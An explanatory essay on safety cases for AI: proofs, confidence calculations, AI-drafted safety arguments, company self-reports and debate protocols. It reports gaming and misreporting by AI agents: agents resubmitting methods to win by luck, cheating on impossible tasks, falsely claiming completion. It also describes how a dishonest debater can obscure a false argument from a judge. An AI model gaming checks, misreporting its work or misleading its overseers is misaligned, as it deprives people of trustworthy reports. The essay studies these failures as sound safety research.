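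In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test its speed, the assumptions behind its proofs, and whether verified functions do what people expect.

Fetzer is right that a proof can't settle how a machine will behave, but a good proof limits the possible causes of misbehavior. If a verified program violates its specification, either the proof checker accepted an invalid proof or one of the assumptions was false, so engineers know what to investigate. They can do this best when someone has written down all the assumptions. Verdi's developers could hardly have tested an assumption about stack memory that they didn't know they were making.

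### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use this kind of proof to control powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, and others can check this proof. The proof may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out completely.

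For example, suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a ten-meter water tank. Nobody can prove much about the AI system itself, so engineers add a simple gate that closes the valve for the next minute whenever the water is above nine meters. The world model is:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + u_t - d_t, \qquad 0 \le u_t \le 1, \quad d_t \ge 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the water level in meters at minute $t$, $u_t$ is the rise due to water flowing in, and $d_t$ is the fall due to water flowing out. The gate makes $u_t = 0$ whenever $h_t > 9$. The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 10 meters.

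The proof has two cases. If the level is at most nine meters, it can rise by at most one meter in the next minute, so it stays at or below ten. If it is between nine and ten meters, the valve is closed and the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below ten meters therefore never overflows, whatever the AI system tries to do.

A gate that never opened the valve would also satisfy the specification. If the tank supplies fire hydrants, the engineers need to specify a minimum level too.

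*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that AI systems could do most of the work of writing such programs and proofs. People wouldn't have to trust those systems, because a simple checker could confirm each proof. The paper also proposes converting what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify, and building hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds related work through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose plan includes a gatekeeper that checks the actions of other AI systems.

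Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that proofs will provide strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Like Fetzer, he starts from the point that proofs are about symbols. He adds that the threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a computer. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need both an extremely accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of the body's starting condition. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems soon enough to help.

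Supporters of the approach reply that a useful model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. The tank proof works for any outflow, so the engineers don't need to predict how much water people will use. Similarly, designers could build a DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences on an approved list, and they wouldn't need to model the human body to prove that it makes nothing else. Someone would still have to show by other means that everything on the list is safe. Such a machine would also be useless for researchers who need new sequences.

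This reply is convincing when engineers can control a dangerous action at a single point, such as a valve. It is much weaker for an AI system that gives advice or writes code for millions of people. The system's effects depend on what those people do, and nobody knows how to write "cause no serious harm" as a formula. Proofs could still secure parts of such a system, like the software that limits which files an agent can open.

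### A certain proof in an uncertain model

The tank proof is simple enough to treat as certain, but it depends on assumptions about the real tank. Suppose the engineers identify five: the sensor is accurate, the valve closes when commanded, the inflow never exceeds one meter per minute, no water enters another way, and the gate's software runs on time. If each has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is $0.99^5$, or about 95%.

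When the model fits, the tank can't overflow. The formula of Ord and colleagues therefore reduces to:

$$P(\text{overflow}) = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times P(\text{overflow}\mid\text{model doesn't fit})$$

If a tank that doesn't fit the model has a 20% chance of overflowing within a year, the total risk is 1% per year. If the engineers have no idea what that chance is, they can say only that the risk is at most 5%. If the risk without the gate was 10%, the gate and its proof would be well worth having. Checking the proof again wouldn't reduce the remaining risk, but testing the assumptions would. If tests raised the engineers' confidence in each assumption to 99.9%, the chance that the model doesn't fit would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

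Running the tank also provides evidence, but mostly about frequent failures. If a tank that doesn't fit the model would overflow in 10% of months, a year without an overflow lowers the chance that the tank doesn't fit from 5% to about 1.5%. If it would overflow in 0.1% of months, a year without an overflow lowers that chance only to about 4.9%.

The AI system could also make overflow more likely when the model is wrong. Suppose its developers reward it for storing as much water as possible, and the sensor reads too low when the water rises quickly. The system could learn to fill the tank in fast bursts without knowing that the sensor is faulty. The gate would then close too late, and the tank would hold more water. A 20% estimate based on ordinary operation would be far too low, and the risk could approach the full 5%.

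## Putting a number on confidence in a safety case

The engineers with the water tank had a proof and five assumptions they could test. Most safety claims about AI models are supported by test results and reasons to think the tests were good, not by a proof. A safety case lays these out so that a reviewer can see which claims depend on which evidence. Britain first formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). People have since proposed many ways to turn the reviewer's judgments into a single probability that the main claim is true.

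### A small safety case and how it can fail

Suppose a company wants to release a small model and claims that it can't give serious help with a cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, shows how to break down a claim like this. A simplified version has four subclaims:

1. The company has identified the realistic ways an attacker could use the model.
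2. The test tasks require the same skills as those attacks.
3. The testers got the model to perform as well as an attacker could.
4. The model failed the test tasks.

Each subclaim needs its own evidence. For the third, the evidence might be a record of the prompts, tools and extra training that the testers tried. The inference is that if all four subclaims are true, the model can't give serious help.

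The case could fail because some evidence is false. For example, a faulty scoring script might have marked correct solutions as failures. The inference could also be weak. A model that can't complete an attack alone might still save a skilled attacker weeks of work, so the main claim could be false even if all four subclaims are true. Finally, a subclaim could be missing. None of the four rules out an attacker improving the model after release by training it on stolen data.

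Safety engineers sort defeaters by which part of the argument they put in doubt. A rebutting defeater directly contradicts a claim, as when a researcher uses the model to break into a real network. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as the faulty script does. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, as the point about skilled attackers does.

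### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a method for assessing safety cases. Reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and only then consider probabilities.

In the first stage, they treat the argument as an approximation to a proof. The subclaims at each step must together guarantee the claim above them. If they don't, the author adds a side-claim that says what else has to be true, such as "a model that fails these tasks on its own can't speed up a skilled attacker". A reviewer who doubts the inference can then dispute that specific claim.

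Test results can't guarantee a claim in this way, so reviewers treat the claim as true once the evidence for it is strong enough. One way to measure that strength is to divide how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true by how likely it would be if the claim were false, then take the logarithm. The ratio is the same one used earlier for a verifier's acceptance.

Suppose a model without hacking skills has a 99% chance of failing every task in a test, and a model with those skills has a 60% chance because the tasks are so hard. Failing every task is then only 1.65 times as likely for the safe model as for the dangerous one, so it is weak evidence of safety. A reviewer who is 95% confident after the test that the model is safe must have been nearly that confident before it.

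In the second stage, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The people writing the safety case can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. A case passes when no credible new information would change the decision, which is a demanding standard for a technology as new as AI.

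A company's own staff may not look hard enough for defeaters, because they want the case to succeed. For example, they might choose unusually difficult test tasks without noticing their own bias. Outside reviewers who are trying to refute the argument can correct for this. One external review of a missile defense system found a risk of accidental launch.

### Four subclaims at 95%

Suppose the reviewers of the small safety case are 95% confident in each of its four subclaims. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the four doubts, 4 × 5% = 20%, so the chance that all four are true is at least 80%, however the subclaims depend on each other. This is called the sum-of-doubts bound.

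If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. This is close to the bound because more than one subclaim is rarely false at once. If the subclaims are either all true or all false, the chance is 95%.

These figures apply to the main claim only if the four subclaims together guarantee it. If the reviewers are also only 95% confident in that inference, the bound drops to 75%, or about 77% if all five judgments are independent. The main claim could still be true when the argument fails, just as a theorem can be true when its proof is flawed, so 75% is a lower limit on confidence in the main claim.

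### The 2025 cyber case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an expanded part of the cyber template. The template's main claim is that deploying an AI system doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. One branch of the argument is that the system wouldn't help with conventional attacks, and the other is that it poses no risk of novel ones.

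Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the second branch relies on a fast response. Its claim is that the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days, and that the attack would cause no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven-day claim has three subclaims, each with a side-claim about its evidence. A further side-claim is that there are no delays between the three steps.

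| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| It revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| It takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

With 80% confidence that there are no delays, the seven confidences multiply to about 17% for the seven-day claim. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts bound is zero. Barrett and colleagues made up the input percentages to illustrate the method, so the 17% is not an estimate for any real company.

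The reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements to reach 95% confidence in this one fragment, whichever of the two methods they used. A full safety case has many more elements, so it would require even higher confidence in each.

Some inputs are predictions, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. Barrett and colleagues tried to get probabilities for such predictions from a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances gave estimates, saw a summary of the others' answers, and revised their estimates for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

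The panel then estimated how likely eight of the template's defeaters were to hold up. It gave seven of them 62% to 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have incentives not to shut systems down. It gave the eighth, the possibility that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning, only 19%. The estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repeat runs.

The repeat runs show that the panel is consistent, but they don't show that it is right, because fifty instances of one model are likely to share mistakes. The Metaculus questions had definite answers, but it is hard to say what would settle a defeater like "cyber risks may outpace monitoring". The panel also tended to avoid extreme probabilities, so it is a poor source for figures that have to be above 99%.

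Barrett and colleagues also used their made-up figures to show how a company could decide which defeater to investigate first. Refuting the first defeater, that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks, would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%. Refuting the second, that people have ignored shutdown procedures under pressure to keep a system online, would raise it only to 20%. They scored each defeater by adding this gain to the chance that the defeater holds up, then dividing by the effort of investigating it. The first scored 1.38 and the second 0.85. The gains are about a tenth the size of the other probabilities, so with equal weights they hardly affect the ranking.

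Doubt about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack is harder to deal with. Assurance 2.0 requires the company to assess the risk from that doubt before accepting it. But the company relied on monitoring because it couldn't foresee the attack, so it has little basis for estimating the harm.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers use methods like Assurance 2.0 as AI systems become more capable, that someone write standard guidelines for assessing confidence, and that people outside the company search for defeaters. They conclude that the probabilities are most useful for comparing versions of an argument, and that nobody should trust the absolute figures. They also expect inability arguments to work only for less capable models. For more capable models, developers would have to argue that they can control or trust them.

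### Choosing a rule for combining subclaims

If an author multiplies confidences, splitting a vague step into five precise ones, each with a small doubt, usually lowers the calculated confidence even though the argument has improved. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. They now choose a rule based on how the subclaims support the claim above them. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

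| How the subclaims work together | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply the confidences, given that the earlier subclaims are true (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible situations | Average the confidences | 85% |
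| Each removes doubts about the same claim in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The results run from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of rule can matter more than the percentages being combined. If the company with the small safety case treated its four necessary subclaims as four independent lines of support, it would report 99.9994% instead of about 81%. A reviewer should check the rule before the percentages. Averaging gives the right answer if exactly one of the situations will arise, but it is too optimistic if the system has to survive all of them.

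Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the 2025 cyber case. They conclude that multiplying the figures for its three subclaims was correct after all, because each subclaim assumes that the previous step succeeded. The result is 22% before allowing for delays between the steps.

### Why doubt about the argument dominates

Instead of claiming that a system is safe, a company can claim that its probability of failure is at most some small number y. Suppose a reviewer has a doubt x about the argument for this claim. If she knows nothing about how the system would behave if the argument were wrong, the cautious choice is to assume that it would certainly fail. The formula of Ord and colleagues then gives:

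$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy$$

With x = 0.1 and y = 0.0001, the bound is 0.10009, or about 10%. Better engineering that reduced y to one in a million would leave the bound at about 10%, but halving the doubt, x, would lower it to about 5%. To get the bound on the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would need to be more than 99.9% confident in the argument.

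The bound is this high because it assumes that the system is certain to fail if the argument is wrong. If the reviewer had good reason to think that the system would fail only 1% of the time in that case, the total would be about 0.1%.

Operation without failures can provide such a reason. Suppose y is the chance of failure each time someone uses the system, and q is the chance per use if the argument is wrong. After n uses without a failure, Bayes' rule gives:

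$$P(\text{next use fails}) \le \frac{(1-x)(1-y)^n\,y + x(1-q)^n\,q}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x(1-q)^n}$$

A system certain to fail would have failed on its first use, so one success rules out q = 1. The worst value of q is now below 1, low enough for the system to have worked so far but high enough to be dangerous. The table uses the worst q for each n, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.0001 as before.

| Uses without failure | Worst value of q | Highest chance that the next use fails |
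|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.014% |

Ten uses without a failure reduce the bound by a factor of about 26, but the reduced bound applies only to the next use. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 without a failure, and then a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000.

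The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent and alike, and that someone notices every failure. These assumptions are reasonable for a valve that opens on command, but much less so for a model that might help with cyberattacks. Attackers hide their successes, and a more skilled attacker may use the model in a way nobody has tried.

### Bayesian networks and belief functions

Bayesian networks can represent dependence between subclaims in more detail. A network has a node for each uncertain fact, arrows showing which facts depend on which, and a table of conditional probabilities for each node. In the small safety case, one node could be "the model hid its abilities during testing", with an arrow to every test result. Ten failed tasks would then count as far weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

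Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for software testing in which a faulty program had a 33% chance of passing its tests. This fell to 13% if the developers tested only against specifications they rated as easy to test. The network shows where better evidence would help, but Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked its input probabilities "from the air". The tables of probabilities can also become very large, since a yes-or-no fact that depends on ten others needs 1,024 of them.

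Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. For example, she could assign 0.6 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.3 to "could be either". Her belief that the system is safe is then 0.6, and the plausibility that it is safe is 0.9, which is one minus her belief that it is unsafe. If she gave only an ordinary probability of 0.6, a reader couldn't tell whether the other 0.4 came from evidence of danger or from a lack of evidence.

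Combining beliefs from different sources is harder. Dempster's original rule multiplies them, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. Suppose one expert gives 0.99 to a network fault and 0.01 to a software fault, while another gives 0.99 to a hardware fault and 0.01 to a software fault. The rule assigns a belief of 1 to a software fault, which both experts thought very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many other rules but haven't agreed on one.

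### Implausible confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. When Graydon and Holloway adapted the methods' published examples, they found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that wasn't suitable for this kind of test.

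In one test of a Dempster-Shafer method, Graydon and Holloway took a system with 21 hazards and replaced the good evidence about one hazard with evidence that it was still a danger. The score for the system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad. They then described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08.

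One of the Bayesian network methods gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when the reviewer was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When that confidence was only 0.1%, the method still gave 86%. A reviewer who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete would have little reason to believe that the system was safe.

These examples show that the methods can go badly wrong, but not how often they do in practice. Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the input probabilities, and most of the papers didn't say how much confidence would be enough to approve a system. They suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

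Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these cases would fail Assurance 2.0's soundness check before anyone calculated confidence, because no reviewer could accept a side-claim with 0.1% confidence as true. If someone did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply the 90% confidence in the other subclaims by 0.1%, giving 0.09% instead of 86%.

This is a good answer to the extreme examples. It helps less when a reviewer accepts a subclaim that deserves only 70% confidence, because the case then passes the first stage and the final figure depends on whether she reports that 70% honestly. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply also doesn't include the tests Graydon and Holloway asked for. It shows that the method avoids some known mistakes, but not that its results predict accidents.

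### Verbal judgments and recorded defeaters

Many practitioners prefer not to use numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce complicated evidence to a single number.

Bloomfield and Rushby use two historical examples to argue that numbers can sharpen a decision if people use them carefully. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Numbers can also mislead people. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that didn't reflect engineers' worry that rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters would fail in the cold.

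Even in Assurance 2.0, an evaluator decides whether a system is safe enough. The probability is meant to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict", according to slides from NCC Group (2024). The evaluator gives her verdict in a written statement that explains why she finds the argument sound, which doubts she explored, and what evidence would prove her wrong.

A verdict given in words can create false reassurance too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes the criticism that safety cases in general create false reassurance because they are very difficult to write adequately or review well. Verdicts in words are also hard to score. If an evaluator calls fifty systems "adequately safe" and two of them cause serious accidents, we can't tell whether she was overconfident unless she said beforehand how many failures to expect.

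The argument for expressing confidence in words instead of a number is strongest when the evaluator has no reliable inputs for a calculation and records every defeater, including those she refuted and those she accepted. Suppose a company later discovers that a novel attack went unnoticed for a month. A manager who had seen only "95% confident" wouldn't know how much to lower that figure. With the full record, she could see that one claim, that such attacks would be detected within a day, was false. She could then find every claim that depended on it and take the system offline while the company repaired the argument.

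## Safety arguments written or judged by AI systems

Writing a safety case and recording every defeater takes a lot of work, so companies have good reason to hand some of it to a language model. The model can draft the argument, search it for defeaters, or judge whether it succeeds.

Suppose a company asks its coding agent to write a safety case for the agent that will replace it. A kernel could check a Lean proof written by the coding agent, but no program can decide whether a set of test tasks resembles real attacks, or whether "serious damage" includes a slow leak of customer data. Experts may disagree about such questions, and they rarely find out who was right, because a system can run for years without an accident even if the argument for its safety was bad. The two agents may also share much of their training, so a fault that makes the new one dangerous could distort the old one's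 argument.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call this kind of work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). It has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgments about it are systematically flawed. People can reliably spot a bus in a photograph, which also has no clear criteria, but they are much less reliable at deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one.

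Scientists make similar mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an aether, and the field gave up the idea only after contrary experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Scientists usually correct such errors by testing their ideas again, but a company can't safely release a dangerous system to find out whether its safety case was wrong.

### Drafting arguments and finding defeaters

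Early experiments used models that are now very old. *CoDefeater* (2024) had GPT-3.5 look for defeaters in two real-world safety cases without showing it any examples, and concluded that the model could help engineers who reviewed its suggestions and asked for more. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tried a newer model on the same task, and *SmartGSN* (2024) mentions work in which GPT-4 wrote whole safety cases.

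*LLMs as Judges* (2025) turned rules for reviewing safety cases into prompts. Language models given these prompts found and described some real problems, but they sometimes made problems up or wrote reviews too generic to be useful.

These results are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. With any model, it is hard to know which defeaters it missed. Researchers can compare its list with one from experts, as *CoDefeater* did, but the comparison can't reveal defeaters that the experts also missed.

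Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters remain unfound. Suppose experts find 20 defeaters, a model finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The model found 60% of the experts' defeaters. If it also found 60% of all defeaters, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are still missing. The true number is higher if experts and models tend to overlook the same defeaters, which may well happen, since separate reviewers often make the same mistakes.

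### Two tests of AI researchers

Much of the evidence in a safety case for an AI system comes from research, and AI agents now do some of that research. Two studies from summer 2026 reached very different conclusions about how well the agents do it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model usually receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

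They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal exists. The same mistake would be dangerous in a safety case, where a failure to find deception is weak evidence if the search was weak.

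The agents could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess each draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that these rejections don't show the AI reviewer was accurate, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Even a reviewer that accepts half of all bad papers would have a one-in-four chance of rejecting both. The repeated reviews add less evidence than they seem to, because they covered successive drafts of the same two papers.

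The human graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Blind review wouldn't necessarily have been more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

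Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a much more specific task. The agents, also running Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or revealing private information. Each kind of misbehavior had three to five public benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

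$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all cases to open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

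The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of about 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. The unseen benchmark avoids this problem because its results weren't used to choose the top method.

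### Why a measurable target helps

Other researchers can check that the models improved in the second study without trusting the agents, because a separate program scored each trained model and the published code can be run again. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to judge whether a question was interesting, whether an experiment was strong enough, and when to start again, and only an expert could tell that they had judged badly.

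A successful test supports only the claim it tested. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Optimizing several benchmarks worked better, but these covered only ten known problems, and the study didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The results are much stronger evidence for a narrow claim, such as that a model flatters users less, than for the claim that it is safe.

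Claude Opus 4.8 monitored the agents for cheating, and the agents ran on the same model. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from this cheating. The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

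In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is much closer to the case of the coding agent and its successor, but the evidence also comes from an audit rather than from behavior after release.

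Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents moving from such tasks to the whole safety argument. A proof generator can learn which errors a verifier misses, and agents trained to win people's approval will similarly tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more research to read, and so less time for each piece.

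None of this requires an agent to have a hidden plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. People can easily catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible, but they have no comparable knowledge when an agent claims to have shown that its successor is honest.

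Even correct research can add up to a bad safety case. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that a model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and together they seem to reduce the probability that it is doing so from 20% to 0.02%. If there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the probability is still about 1%.

### What AI companies report about themselves

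In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

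Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate instance of Claude rated how automated they were (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

A small bias in the ratings could change the result a lot. About 90% of the work was rated AL3 (a person directs Claude closely) or above. If Claude rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share of AL4 work would be about 19%, not 26%. The bias could also run the other way. Having people outside Anthropic rate a sample of the tasks would show its direction, and Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators the access to verify such figures.

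METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has looked at a related question inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This doesn't confirm the 26%, because the two figures measure different things.

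METR's conclusion comes from outside Anthropic, but readers can't retrace how METR reached it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this so that confidential information wouldn't speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as Tymoczko's imaginary mathematicians trusted Simon. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

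In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

This would address part of the criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that people often write AI safety cases after development to justify releasing a model. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

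IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that an internal advisory group and a board committee may review its safety decisions.

| Question | Who answers it | Who checks the answer |
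|---|---|---|
| How much of Anthropic's AI research does Claude lead? | A separate instance of Claude | Outside evaluators, under Anthropic's plan |
| Which of roughly 100,000 flagged agent transcripts a week at Anthropic are serious? | Automated reviewers | People, for about 50 of them |
| How much is AI speeding up research at Anthropic? | METR | Readers can't see most of the key evidence |
| Is an OpenAI training run safe enough to continue? | The managers responsible for the run | Senior managers with vetoes, possibly an advisory group and a board committee |

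OpenAI's heads of research both review safety cases and answer for them in their performance evaluations. That gives them a reason to be careful, but also a stake in the run going ahead. Of the four answers in the table, only METR's comes from someone outside the company.

### Debate before a weaker judge

If people can't evaluate a long safety argument, a second AI system might be able to show them where it fails. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge, who could be a person. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to attack. They repeat this until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle. If every claim has ten parts and the debaters go down four levels, the argument has 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one.

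Debate works if the opponent can find the mistake. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater splits a false claim into parts so that only one is wrong, and neither debater can work out which.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The opponent therefore has to guess which range contains a factor, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. The debater then splits that range into ten, and the opponent has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that every guess was right is 1 in 100,000. If any guess is wrong, the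 claim the opponent attacks is true and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge can't just side with an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say that about any sound argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the first debater, now called the prover, still splits the claim into parts. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is correct instead of picking one to attack. In the example, it could give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. These estimates imply that, on average, one range contains a factor, which counts against the claim that the number is prime.

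The prover can win only by showing that the estimates are wrong. But it can't find the factor either, so it can't tell which of the 90% estimates should have been 0% and which should have been 100%. If it hides the mistake among ten new parts in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/10², or 1%. An honest opponent therefore only has to be calibrated about the parts, and no longer has to solve a problem that is too hard for both of them.

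The guarantee depends on the assumption that, roughly, small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the answer to the main question. Long chains of necessary claims often fail this stability condition because small doubts about many claims can add up to a large one.

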